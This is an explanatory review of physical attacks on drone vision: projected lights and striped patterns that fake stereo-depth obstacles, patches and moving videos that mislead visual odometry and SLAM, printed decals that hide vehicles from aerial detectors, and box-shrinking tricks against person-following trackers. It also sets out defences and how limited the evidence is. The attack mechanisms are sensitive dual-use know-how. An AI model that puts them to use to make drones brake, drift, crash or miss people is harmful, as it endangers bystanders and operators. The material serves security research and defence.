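Suppose f is 700 pixels and b is 0.12 metres, so f·b is 84. A disparity of 10 pixels then means a distance of 8.4 metres. If the software matches the point to the wrong point in the other image and gets a disparity of 84 pixels, the computed distance is 1 metre and the drone brakes unnecessarily. If the disparity is too small, say 5 pixels, the obstacle seems to be 16.8 metres away and the drone may brake too late.

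Small matching errors affect stereo depth most for distant objects. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the precision of stereo depth falls with the square of the distance. In its example, a one-pixel error changes the estimated depth by about 5 centimetres at 2 metres, but by 0.8 to 0.9 metres at 8.4 metres.

The difficult step, called stereo matching, is finding the right pairs. A simple matching program takes a small block of pixels in the left image, compares it with blocks along the same row of the right image and picks the most similar one. It can pick the wrong block when one camera's view of a point is blocked, or when several places in the row look alike.

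A common safeguard is to match from left to right, then from right to left, and discard any pixel where the two results disagree. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this check rejected 1,440 of 10,000 pixels, mostly around blocked views and the edges of objects. The check is less useful against an attack that creates a convincing false pair, because if a bright spot in the left image best resembles one in the right, the reverse search will probably find the same pair.

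### False obstacles made of light

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, used projected light to create such false pairs. They shone two separate lights at a stereo camera so that a different one looked brighter in each image. The matching software then paired the two brightest spots as if they were one object. If the lights are a distance s apart, the false disparity includes both the baseline and this gap:

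false disparity = f·(b + s)/z, so false distance = z·b/(b + s).

The false obstacle is therefore always closer than the lights. A variant uses lens flare, the coloured spots that appear when strong light reflects inside a lens. The software can pair a flare spot in one image with one in the other. Flare can appear when the light is just outside the camera's view, so this variant sometimes worked from there.

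The researchers tested two stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and a commercial drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. They report a maximum attack range of 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. These figures cover any false distance, but the drone's obstacle avoidance reacted only to obstacles closer than 6 metres. At 15 metres, the drone displayed a false distance of 16 metres, which would not have made it brake. The maximum range for creating a false obstacle within 6 metres was 13 metres at night. The paper gives the daytime figure as 7 metres in some places and 8 in others.

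"Daytime" here meant 4,000 lux, about the brightness of a dull day. Direct sunlight is more than ten times as bright, and the researchers found that the attack could fail above 4,000 lux. The camera shortens its exposure in bright surroundings, so the added light stands out less. The researchers tested each arrangement of the lights only three times at each setting. Even if all three attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

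The attacker had only coarse control over the false distance. Zhou and colleagues write that most of the measured distances matched their geometric model, and at night this was largely true for one arrangement of the lights. For another, with the lights 4 to 8 metres from the drone, the model predicted a false obstacle at about 1 metre, but the drone displayed distances between 10.5 and 16 metres. An attacker who only wants the drone to stop may not need better control, because any distance under 6 metres makes it stop.

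In flight tests, the false obstacle made the drone brake and hover while its pilot was still pushing the stick forward. In a mode where the drone follows a person and steers around obstacles, it drifted off its path. Obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot in the modes tested, so a false obstacle can control the drone's movement. With avoidance switched off, a false distance has no such effect. The drone flew at only 1 metre per second and 2 to 3 metres above the ground, and Zhou and colleagues note that greater speed or height could make the attack fail.

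They explored more complex manoeuvres in simulation, with the ArduPilot autopilot connected to AirSim. A false obstacle to the front right made the simulated drone drift left, and one that appeared and disappeared made it rock back and forth. The researchers inserted these false distances directly into the data that AirSim sent to the autopilot, so the simulation does not show whether an attacker could produce them that precisely with light.

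The RealSense camera can also project an infrared pattern and measure how objects distort it, which offered a possible defence. However, the false obstacle still appeared in every test with this function switched on. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the strong light washed out the infrared pattern. Both ways of measuring depth rely on the same kind of optical sensor, so one bright light can disrupt both. Radar or a laser scanner might have shown that the obstacle was not there, but the study did not test either.

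The attack also misled older matching programs and three neural networks of the time. When the researchers ran images from their real-world attack through the networks, the attack failed in only one of the six combinations, where a network called AANet removed the false obstacle created by lens flare. A study from September 2026 found a related weakness in newer models, though they might react differently to the same light.

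### Repeating patterns

In stereo matching, a repeating pattern creates several plausible pairs without any bright light. Suppose a striped surface is 8.4 metres away, with a true disparity of 10 pixels, and its stripes repeat every 4 pixels in the image. A block of the left image then looks the same as blocks in the right image at disparities of 6, 10 and 14 pixels, which correspond to distances of 14, 8.4 and 6 metres. The software has little basis for choosing the correct one.

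Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can influence which of these distances the software picks. They trace the weakness to how a camera divides a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns its two images. On a ZED2 stereo camera, simple repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The attack does not have to be optimised against a particular neural network.

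The researchers tested a wide range of systems:

- block matching (BM) and semi-global block matching (SGBM), two widely used conventional programs
- three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, which combines stereo images with laser measurements
- two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435

PSMNet was also one of the networks that DoubleStar misled in 2021, while MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch are newer. These networks differ in design but have a similar weakness, which suggests that better training alone won't remove it.

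Repetition doesn't always work, though. *DepthVanish* (2025) tried repeating a pattern inside a patch 7 metres away, and the stereo system estimated 7.1 metres. Making the object disappear from the depth map required optimising the gaps in the pattern. Repetition alone probably fails in some cases because it makes several false distances match about as well as the true one, so small differences in how the pattern falls on the pixels decide which distance the system chooses.

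*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested patches optimised pixel by pixel on nine stereo models and found another weakness, that a patch made for one model consistently transferred poorly to others. The study's own method searches for structured patterns that break the stereo-matching assumptions that many models share. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) instead covered a whole object with a computed texture, so that the attack would work from several angles and the object would blend into its background in the depth map.

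The system tests in *Illusion of Depth* used cars, not drones. In one real-vehicle test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving program. The researchers also tested the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and part of the car then seemed closer than it was.

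The university says that the weakness could also cause a drone to swerve or collide, but the team did not test this in flight. A single patch that falsely appears close can be enough to make a drone brake. To hide an obstacle, the pattern would probably have to make most of the visible surface appear farther away, because the drone could still react to any part whose distance it measured correctly. Ordinary fences and other regular structures can cause the same errors without an attacker, so drone developers have a reason to fix the problem even if attacks are rare.

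Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop the attack. Their own defence detects and suppresses false distances using the similarity scores that stereo matching produces for each possible pair. On an ordinary surface, one pair usually scores clearly better than the rest, while a repeating pattern gives several pairs similar scores. The University of Florida reports that the team added this kind of check to conventional programs and modified the neural networks to react differently to repeated patterns.

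Some existing software already has a similar check. *Introduction to Computer Vision* explains that the version of block matching in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, marks a pixel as invalid if it has no clear unique match. The striped patterns still misled block matching, so the details of the check matter. A drone also needs a rule for the gaps such a check leaves. If it treats missing distances as free space, it may hit the fence, and if it treats them as obstacles, the pattern can still stop it.

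An attacker with access to the aircraft could change the camera instead of the scene. Earlier studies of such attacks used camera stickers or extra optics. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines physical imperfections such as scratches on the lens.

### How a drone works out its own movement

The stereo equation also explains visual localisation. If a camera moves sideways by a distance t, a stationary point at distance z shifts by f·t/z pixels in the opposite direction. Stereo depth software knows the distance between the cameras and calculates z, while visual localisation software calculates the camera's movement t.

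A single camera can't determine both t and z from images alone, because the images would look the same if the movement and all the distances in the scene doubled. The software needs something else to set the scale, such as a second camera, a height sensor, an inertial sensor or an object of known size, like the gates in a drone race.

Visual odometry adds up these small movements to estimate the path. Visual SLAM, short for simultaneous localisation and mapping, also builds a map of the features it finds and uses it to correct the estimated path when the camera returns to a familiar place. Both methods assume that most of what the camera sees is stationary. If a large part of the picture moves, the software may mistake that for camera movement.

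Many drones hover using optical flow, a simpler form of visual localisation. A downward-facing camera measures how far the ground appears to move between images. Suppose a drone is hovering at 3 metres, its camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, and the image of the ground shifts by 14 pixels. The software calculates a movement of 14 × 3/700 = 0.06 metres. At 30 images a second, that is a speed of 1.8 metres per second, and the drone corrects for it. If the pattern on the ground was moving and the drone was not, the correction makes the drone follow the pattern, as Brighente explains in the university lecture *Drones Security and Privacy*.

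A common way to measure this shift is the Lucas–Kanade method. It assumes that a point keeps the same brightness as it moves, which gives one equation for each pixel:

Iₓ·u + Iᵧ·v + Iₜ = 0,

where Iₓ and Iᵧ are the changes in brightness across and down the image, Iₜ is the change over time, and u and v are the unknown movements. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the method assumes that neighbouring pixels move together and finds the movement that best fits all their equations. It works best at corners, where brightness changes in both directions. In the version that Brighente describes, the drone then averages the movement of all the corners it has found, so an attacker has to supply many false ones to have much influence.

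Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, were among the first to use this to attack drones. They showed in simulation how an attacker could mislead the Lucas–Kanade method, then demonstrated the attack on two consumer drones, an AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter with the APM 2.5 autopilot.

Their proposed defence was RANSAC (random sample consensus). The program picks a few features at random, calculates the movement they imply and counts how many other features match it. After many attempts, it keeps the movement with the most matches. Suppose 60 of 100 features are stationary and 40 belong to a false pattern that shifts by 10 pixels. A simple average gives a movement of 4 pixels, while RANSAC gives zero. If 60 features belong to the false pattern, the average is 6 pixels and RANSAC gives the full 10. RANSAC works well against a minority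 of false features but can give a larger error than averaging if they are the majority. Davidson and colleagues also proposed a more robust version that gives features different weights.

### A still pattern that distorts the estimated path

A stationary pattern can mislead visual odometry if the system uses a neural network. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) computed patches against TartanVO, a network that estimates movement from pairs of images. They used projected gradient descent to increase the distance between the estimated and true positions over a whole flight. The training flights were rendered views of a city, with the patch on the side of a building like a large advertising board.

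After 10 metres, the estimated position was off by about 26% of the distance travelled, even without a patch. One patch optimised on other flights raised the error to 61%, or about 6 metres. Random patterns and a scrambled version of the patch slightly reduced the error, so the patch's exact structure mattered, not just its colours or contrast.

The patch was 30 metres square and filled 22% of the picture on average. A smaller one, 18.75 metres square, filled 7.5% and raised the error to only 31%. Few attackers could put up a pattern of either size unnoticed, although a smaller pattern could fill as much of the picture if the camera were closer.

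The effect nearly disappeared in a closed-loop test, in which the estimated position determined where the simulated drone flew next. With the patch, the error after 45 metres was 71% of the distance travelled, compared with about 63% without it. The patch therefore added 3 to 4 metres to an error of more than 28 metres. This was the best result from four versions of the patch, tested on only ten flights, so it's weak evidence that a patch can redirect a drone.

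Nemcovsky and colleagues also used video from a small DJI Tello drone in an indoor arena. They added the patch to the recorded images digitally, so the drone never reacted to it. After 1.56 metres, a patch optimised on other flights raised the average error from about 23 to 30 centimetres.

### A moving picture that shifts the estimated position

A computed patch exploits a particular neural network, but a moving picture can also mislead conventional visual SLAM, which matches features without one. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks…*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with what they call the Phantom Path Attack. They projected a video of high-contrast shapes, all moving the same way, in front of a camera running ORB-SLAM3, a widely used SLAM program. The program tracked the shapes as if they were part of the room and calculated that the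 camera was moving in the opposite direction.

Repeating patterns can help an attack on stereo depth, but they hindered this attack. ORB-SLAM3 needs distinctive corners that it can recognise in the next image. With a checkerboard video, it usually failed to start, so there was no position estimate to falsify. An attacker who wants to steer the estimate has to avoid this failure, because a drone that loses its position may stop or land.

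The study's largest error, 252 metres, came from a test without a drone, in which a real camera stood still 0.8 metres from the screen for 30 seconds. The paper's text does not specify which mode of ORB-SLAM3 the researchers used. If it used a single camera without depth data, it could not have determined the true scale, and the figure in metres would mean little.

In a simulated version of the same test, the largest error was only about 125 metres. With one of the videos, the simulated error fell from 81 metres when the screen filled 54% of the view to 13 metres when it filled 46%. The real camera still showed errors of more than 120 metres at the greatest distance tested, 1.3 metres. Ebine and colleagues attribute the difference to the real camera's larger view of the screen. The simulation therefore underestimated the attack, although simulations can also overestimate attacks.

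The researchers then simulated a whole flight through a warehouse in Unity, a video game engine. The drone was supposed to fly straight, 3 metres above the floor, towards a screen 60 metres from its starting point. The video on the screen moved downwards, so ORB-SLAM3 calculated that the drone was rising, and the controller made it descend. With the largest screen, 9 metres high and 12 metres wide, the drone ended up about 70 metres below its starting point.

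The starting point was on the warehouse floor and the drone flew 3 metres above it, so a real drone would have crashed after descending 3 metres. The 70-metre figure mainly shows that the simulated drone could continue through the floor. The useful result is that the attack could cause a crash in this setup. Smaller screens caused smaller deviations. Even without an attack, the drone's estimated height was wrong by several metres, which is too much for a flight this low.

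The simulation also left out several things that could protect a real drone. It used a simplified model of the aircraft's movement and no autopilot program such as ArduPilot or PX4. Ebine and colleagues note that commercial drones may combine more sensors, that the attacker has to know the route, and that the drone has to come very close to the picture. They consider the attack unlikely to work outdoors.

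Two related studies suggest that the weakness is not limited to this setup. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori found in simulation that a patch with moving content caused serious errors in visual odometry for vehicles. In the earlier *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues used an inconspicuous patch to alter the position estimates of visual SLAM. Both studies concern road vehicles or robots in general. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) could help researchers compare localisation programs, because it applies the same disturbance to each one and finds the severity at which it fails. The tool was designed around problems like fog, dirty lenses and lost frames.

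### How far inertial sensors limit the error

A drone's inertial measurement unit doesn't depend on the camera. If the images suggest a sudden acceleration that the accelerometers didn't measure, the flight software can reject the images. Ebine and colleagues proposed this defence but did not test it, although their camera, the RealSense D435i, has a built-in inertial sensor and ORB-SLAM3 can use inertial data.

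Inertial sensors also have errors, which grow over time. To find the drone's acceleration, the software has to subtract gravity, so it needs to know which way is down. If its estimate of the tilt is wrong by 0.3°, it calculates a false sideways acceleration of about 0.05 metres per second squared. After t seconds, this produces a position error of ½ × 0.05 × t², which is 0.1 metres after 2 seconds, 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 22.5 metres after 30 seconds. Real sensors can be better or worse, but the calculation gives a rough idea of which false movements inertial sensors could expose if the attacker has not tampered with them.

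By this measure, inertial sensors would easily expose the patch of Nemcovsky and colleagues. It caused an error of about 6 metres in a 2-second flight, when inertial drift would be only about 0.1 metres. The researchers gave TartanVO no inertial data except the true length of each movement, so their results apply mainly to drones that navigate by camera alone.

The largest errors in the Phantom Path study would also be easy to detect. To move 252 metres in 30 seconds from rest, the camera would have had to accelerate steadily at 0.56 metres per second squared, about eleven times the assumed inertial error. A slower false movement would be harder to detect. If an undetected error of 0.05 metres per second squared also affected the vertical direction, the height error would reach 3 metres after about 11 seconds, enough to bring the simulated drone down to the floor. At its top speed of 5 metres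 per second, however, the drone would cover 55 metres in that time, and the screen would fill only a small part of its view for most of that distance. A pressure sensor or a downward distance sensor could also detect the descent.

Hovering drones are more exposed because the false pattern can stay in view for much longer. A false drift with the same small acceleration would reach 1 metre per second after 20 seconds and move the drone by 10 metres. Satellite positioning would normally correct this outdoors, but indoors optical flow may be the only source of information about horizontal movement. ArduPilot's developers were combining optical flow with inertial data by 2014. In one test reported in *Fusion of optical flow measurements into the Navigation EKF* (Riseborough, 2014), satellite positioning was switched off after 50 seconds, leaving the filter only a magnetometer and optical flow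 to correct its inertial estimate.

A filter can't reject data from its other sensors indefinitely either. Brighente describes how ArduPilot rejects a satellite position that is too far from the inertial prediction, then widens the allowed margin until it accepts a new measurement. The margin has to grow because the prediction becomes less reliable. If a filter treated camera data the same way, it could reject a false movement at first and accept it later.

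Research on accidental camera failures shows the same limits. *ICD-Net* (2025) uses a neural network to improve inertial estimates, which helps a drone track its position when the camera image is lost. In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) found that localisation with a camera and an inertial sensor can still drift in places with repetitive or poor texture. Their drone dropped markers or marked walls to create features it could track, which reduced the average position error by about 35% in corridor tests. Inertial sensors can help while camera data is missing, but the drone eventually needs reliable images or another source of position.

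For stereo depth, inertial sensors offer less protection because they don't measure the distance to obstacles. They could help only once the drone has moved, when the software can compare the distance flown with the change in the obstacle's distance. If the drone flies 1 metre towards a stationary wall, the wall should be 1 metre closer. In the DoubleStar attack, with lights 1 metre apart and cameras 0.12 metres apart, the false obstacle would come only about 0.11 metres closer. The software could notice the difference, but a bird or another drone flying away would look similar. With the striped surface in the earlier example, the false obstacle at 6 metres would come about 0.7 metres closer, which is harder to distinguish from a real one. A drone that brakes immediately also moves too little for the comparison to work.

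## Printed patterns that hide objects from an aerial detector

A drone can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, but it needs an object detector to search for people, count vehicles or keep clear of a crowd. The detector reports an object only if it gives a box around that object a high enough score. A printed pattern on or beside the object can lower the score, so the detector may miss an object that a person would notice at once in the same picture.

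### How a pattern lowers the score

Many of these studies attack YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. It divides the image into three grids, from coarse to fine, and proposes three boxes for each cell. Each box gets an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is to contain an object. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the grids have 8, 16 and 32 cells per side, so the detector proposes 3 × (64 + 256 + 1,024) = 4,032 boxes. It discards every box that scores below a threshold, often 0.5. If several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

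Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, and Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3 models trained to find cars from above. Both attacks are white-box. They look for the pattern P that minimises

L(P) = highest objectness score + δ·NPS(P) + γ·TV(P),

where δ and γ set the weight of two penalties. The first term uses the highest score because a single surviving box is enough to reveal the car. If the attacker minimised the average over 4,032 boxes instead, the result could look excellent while one box stayed at 0.9.

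The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far each colour in the pattern is from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Without this penalty, the optimisation could rely on a vivid colour that the printer replaces with a duller one. Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it favours larger areas of similar colour over fine speckle, which a printer or a distant camera would blur.

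Woo and Lee varied the weight of the smoothness penalty in digital tests. Without the penalty, a pattern around the car lowered the objectness scores by 33% on average. A moderate weight lowered them by about 80%, but a very heavy one lowered them by only 47%, because the pattern became almost a single colour. The penalty probably helps even when nothing is printed because the software shrinks the pattern to fit the image, which removes fine detail.

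### What changes when the camera looks down

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculated how much of a pattern's detail a drone's camera captures. In their simulated camera, one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground from a height of 40 metres. A 2-metre-wide decal is therefore about 71 pixels across at 20 metres, 36 at 40 metres and 24 at 60 metres. Their decal has 256 colour samples along each side, so at 40 metres each camera pixel blends a block of about 7 by 7 samples into one colour.

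An oblique view removes more detail, because a flat decal on a roof appears half as long from 60° off the vertical. Haze reduces the contrast between the decal's colours, and the drone's movement blurs them. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which blurs the image by nearly two pixels at 40 metres.

A steep camera angle can also help the attacker. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested patterns covering a vehicle's bodywork in the driving simulator CARLA. The patterns worked better from higher angles, which hid the tyres and other unpainted parts that helped the detector recognise the vehicle.

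A digital attack avoids most of these losses. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested one at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They added a faint pattern to whole video frames of vehicles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. A pattern computed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres cut YOLOv3's mean average precision at the other distances from 55% to 7%, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

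Distance mattered little because the attack added the pattern digitally after the image was captured, so the pattern kept all its detail however small the vehicle looked. A printed pattern would shrink in the image along with the vehicle, so the study provides little evidence of how well one would work at those distances. The type of camera mattered much more. A pattern computed for daytime infrared images reduced the detector's score on visible-light images by only 29%, and a pattern computed for visible light reduced it on daytime infrared images by only 7%.

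### Patterns on the roof and on the ground

Du and colleagues tested two designs of printed pattern outdoors. One was a sheet for the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, so an attacker could prepare the place and park there without altering the vehicle. They computed the patterns on photographs of the two places where they later tested them. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The cars in the car park stood too close together for the strips, so the researchers tested only roof patterns there.

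Woo and Lee recomputed both designs and added a third, with strips on only two sides of the car. They pasted the patterns into images of the side street. They took their outdoor figures from the measurements Du and colleagues published in 2021, as they note in their table, so the comparison between digital and outdoor results still depends on a single outdoor experiment.

| Pattern | Digital: average fall in objectness | Digital: mean average precision (56.2% without a pattern) | Outdoors: grey car's score, as a share of normal | Outdoors: white car's score, as a share of normal |
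|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, on the roof | 72.6% | 6.0% | 25% | 29% |
| Computed, around the car | 85.5% | 7.5% | 43% | 75% |
| Computed, on two sides | 67.4% | 10.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random, on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random, around the car | 20.7% | 27.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The outdoor columns compare the two designs on the same parked cars, in sunlight, on the side street. The strips around the car lowered objectness most in the digital tests, but the roof pattern did better outdoors on both cars. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors or a change of viewpoint shift the strips relative to it. The strips may also have been too narrow. They were 20 centimetres wide, which would be less than four pixels at 40 metres in the simulated camera of Shrestha and colleagues. Neither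 explanation has been tested separately.

The reversal is less surprising when judged by mean average precision, which fell furthest with the roof pattern even in the digital tests, from 56.2% to 6.0%. The two metrics can disagree because mean average precision depends on whether correct boxes still rank above false ones, while the other metric measures how far the scores fall. With a detection threshold of 0.5, for example, a car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.55 is still detected, but a smaller fall from 0.6 to 0.45 hides it.

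The random patterns show another weakness of the digital scores. A random pattern on the roof reduced mean average precision to 20.0%, a drop nearly three quarters as large as the one the computed pattern caused. Much of the computed pattern's effect therefore came from simply putting an unfamiliar object on the car.

Woo and Lee also tried adding artificial rain, fog, snow and lighting changes while computing the patterns. This weakened all three designs when measured by the fall in objectness, even on test images with the same weather effects, and they conclude that it doesn't help. But it made all three designs stronger when measured by mean average precision. Du and colleagues printed only patterns computed without weather effects, so the outdoor tests don't show whether adding them helps.

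The results from the drone were less consistent than those from the building. Woo and Lee's abstract reports that the roof pattern reduced scores to between 20% and 34% of normal, but this range covers only the side street. In the car park, scores fell to 21% of normal for the blue car, 51% for the grey car and 75% for the white one. The detector had already scored the blue car lower than the others before the attack. If the white car's normal score was 0.9, its average under attack was about 0.67, still well above the threshold. The greater height could explain the weaker effect, but the scene and the printed pattern also differed.

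### Designing for a real printer

Shrestha and colleagues applied the physical limits while computing the pattern, rather than checking afterwards whether it would survive printing. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured the result. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid than the requested ones. A general list of printable colours, such as the one used to compute a standard non-printability score, can therefore differ a lot from the colours a particular printer and paper produce.

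The researchers defined five levels of realism. Level 0 allows any pixel values. Level 1 removes detail too fine for the camera, and level 2 also discourages abrupt colour changes except along the edges of a reference design, an ordinary cargo marking. Level 3 restricts the colours to those the printer can produce, and level 4 keeps the pattern close to the reference design. In a matched comparison with a decal 1.2 metres wide, the attack's success rate against one model fell from 4.2% at level 0 to 0.1% at level 4.

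An attack counted as successful if a model found the vehicle in the original image but missed it when the decal was added. The researchers tested four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. The tests used 2,534 simulated images of three vehicles not used in the optimisation. For comparison, the researchers placed the unaltered cargo marking on the same vehicles at the same size.

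With larger, 2-metre decals, the attack hid vehicles from the detectors in only 2.9% to 6.8% of cases. The ordinary marking alone accounted for a third to nine tenths of these cases, depending on the detector and the colours. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points, on YOLOv8n, a small detector from 2023. Some segmentation models were much more vulnerable. The largest gain was 59.6 points, on a model that found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal.

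Limiting the optimisation to the measured colours did not always weaken the attack. Over three runs, the measured colours worked better than an evenly spaced set on three of six conventional segmentation models, and worse on two of the four detectors. Further tests ruled out the vividness and number of the colours as explanations. Three sets with the same number of colours and the same lightness and vividness, but different hues, had success rates between 3.5% and 13.6%. Shrestha and colleagues do not identify the cause.

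Height had a clearer effect. Against SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model used in the optimisation, the decal succeeded in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, its success rate fell from 29% within 10° of the vertical to zero beyond 60°. The detectors showed no such clear pattern, probably because the decal had little effect on them at any height or angle.

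Impressive digital examples can be misleading. In one test, researchers computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 overhead images, and all 24 attacks succeeded. A single decal meant to work on every vehicle succeeded in only 10 of the images. It also removed only 3% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, compared with 26% for the individual patterns. The single decal's results are the relevant ones because an attacker can't reprint a decal for every frame of a flight.

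For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above, at distances chosen to match real flight heights. The RetinaNet detector found the model in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated height range, with and without the decal. By the calculation used earlier for crash-free flights, the decals' true success rate at hiding the model could still be up to 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3% at 95% confidence.

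That limit comes from a small sample. The attack's success rate against RetinaNet in simulation was only 5.1%, and at that rate 21 independent trials would produce no success about a third of the time. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to 35%. The only physical success came from closer than the simulated range, which fits the effect of height but is a single photograph. The researchers couldn't physically test the attack's strongest simulated results, which were against segmentation, because the segmentation model found the unmarked vehicles well enough in only 5 of 24 photographs.

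Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies as independent signs of a gap between digital and physical results. One, by Woo and Lee, takes its outdoor data from Du and colleagues. The other, by Hartnett and colleagues in 2022, found that printed attacks on overhead detectors were substantially harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested.

### Newer detectors and larger patterns

Recent studies have moved from patches to patterns that cover the whole object. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand. Patches from two earlier methods lowered the average precision of the 2022 detector ViTDet only from 98% to 89%, while digitally repainting the whole car lowered it to 12%. Designs computed against another detector, Faster R-CNN, also lowered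 the average precision of YOLOv8 from 95% to 19%.

The software of Fang and colleagues makes a new design for each photograph, so these figures have the same weakness as those for the individual patterns in the decal study. The method also doesn't model the car's three-dimensional shape or changes in viewpoint. In a physical test, the researchers projected designs onto small 3D-printed cars, and the detector's confidence dropped clearly. The effect can therefore persist when a camera captures the design, but the test is weak evidence about a painted car seen from a moving drone.

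In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide a person from detectors. In digital tests, a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93% of cases. The same pattern worked in 66% of cases on YOLOv8 and 56% on YOLOv9, a detector from 2024, but in only 40% on the much older YOLOv3, so a newer detector was not necessarily safer. Success on other detectors also depended on which detector the pattern was computed against, since one computed against YOLOv8 worked in only 14% of cases on YOLOv9.

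Without training on people of different apparent sizes, the attack's success rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59%. Yan and colleagues also had a person wear a printed shirt and trousers in front of a drone's camera, and reported that the pattern remained effective as pose, angle and distance changed. But they had computed the pattern only for cameras 2° to 18° above the horizontal, so the result applies to a low or distant drone, not to one overhead.

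### What a digital success rate predicts outdoors

A digital test gives the attacker exact colours and perfect placement. A pattern that fails under those conditions will probably fail outdoors too, so digital tests are useful for ruling out weak designs. A high digital score shows that the model has a weakness, but not how often a printed pattern would exploit it. It may not even show which of two designs would work better, as the strips around the car demonstrate. Digital scores are more informative if the test uses one fixed pattern for all images, unfamiliar vehicles, the planned flight heights and an ordinary object of the same size for comparison.

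All these tests were open-loop, so even an accurate outdoor rate for single images would not be the rate at which a drone misses a vehicle. A drone sees a vehicle from the side before passing overhead. At a height of 40 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, its view of the vehicle takes about 4.6 seconds to change from 60° to 30° off the vertical. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in fewer than 8% of images at those angles, so the drone would have many chances to find the vehicle before reaching the position where the decal works best.

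## Attacks on drones that follow a person or vehicle

A detector processes each image separately, so a pattern must work in every frame to keep a car hidden. A tracker uses its previous result to find the target in the next frame, so one error can carry over into later frames. A drone that follows someone steers using the tracker's bounding box, and an attacker who can change the box can move the drone.

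### How the drone keeps its distance

The operator first selects a person or vehicle on the screen, and the software stores that part of the image as a template. In each new frame, the tracker searches the area around the target's previous bounding box for the best match to the template. SiamRPN, a widely studied tracker from 2018, typically searches an area about four times the size of the box. It proposes several boxes, gives each a confidence score and keeps the highest-scoring one. The drone then moves to keep that box centred and at its original size. Controllers commonly ignore boxes with low confidence scores, so an attacker needs to make the tracker give a high score to a wrong box.

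The size of the box can stand in for distance because objects look smaller farther away. In a simple pinhole camera, an object of length s at distance d has a length in the image of

p = f·s/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres appears 170 pixels tall, and the drone will try to keep the box at 170 pixels. Now suppose an attack makes the tracker report half the person's true height. The box shrinks to 85 pixels and the drone flies forward. The box returns to 170 pixels only when the person's true height in the image is 340 pixels, which happens at 5 metres.

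In general, if the tracker reports a fraction r of the true length and the original distance was d₀, the drone stops where

r·f·s/d = f·s/d₀, so d = r·d₀.

A constant error therefore brings the drone closer but then has no further effect. To pull it from 10 metres to 0.5 metres, the attacker must reduce r to 0.05.

Xie and colleagues adapt this derivation for FlyTrap, their umbrella attack. The false box lies on the umbrella, so its size depends on the umbrella's length as well as on r. If λ is the umbrella's length divided by the person's height, the drone stops at λ·r·d₀. With an umbrella 1 metre across, a person 1.7 metres tall and a box half as long as the umbrella, a drone that started at 10 metres would stop at about 2.9 metres.

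The paper derives this result using lengths but defines its "shrink rate" as a ratio of areas, which can be confusing. A box with half the area has sides 0.71 times as long, so without the umbrella's extra factor it would bring the drone from 10 metres away to 7.1 metres. Halving the distance would require a box with a quarter of the area.

### Earlier attacks on trackers

Most early attacks changed the image data. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), a recent study of drone trackers, gives the usual objective:

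maximise L(F(z, s + δ), y), while no pixel changes by more than ε,

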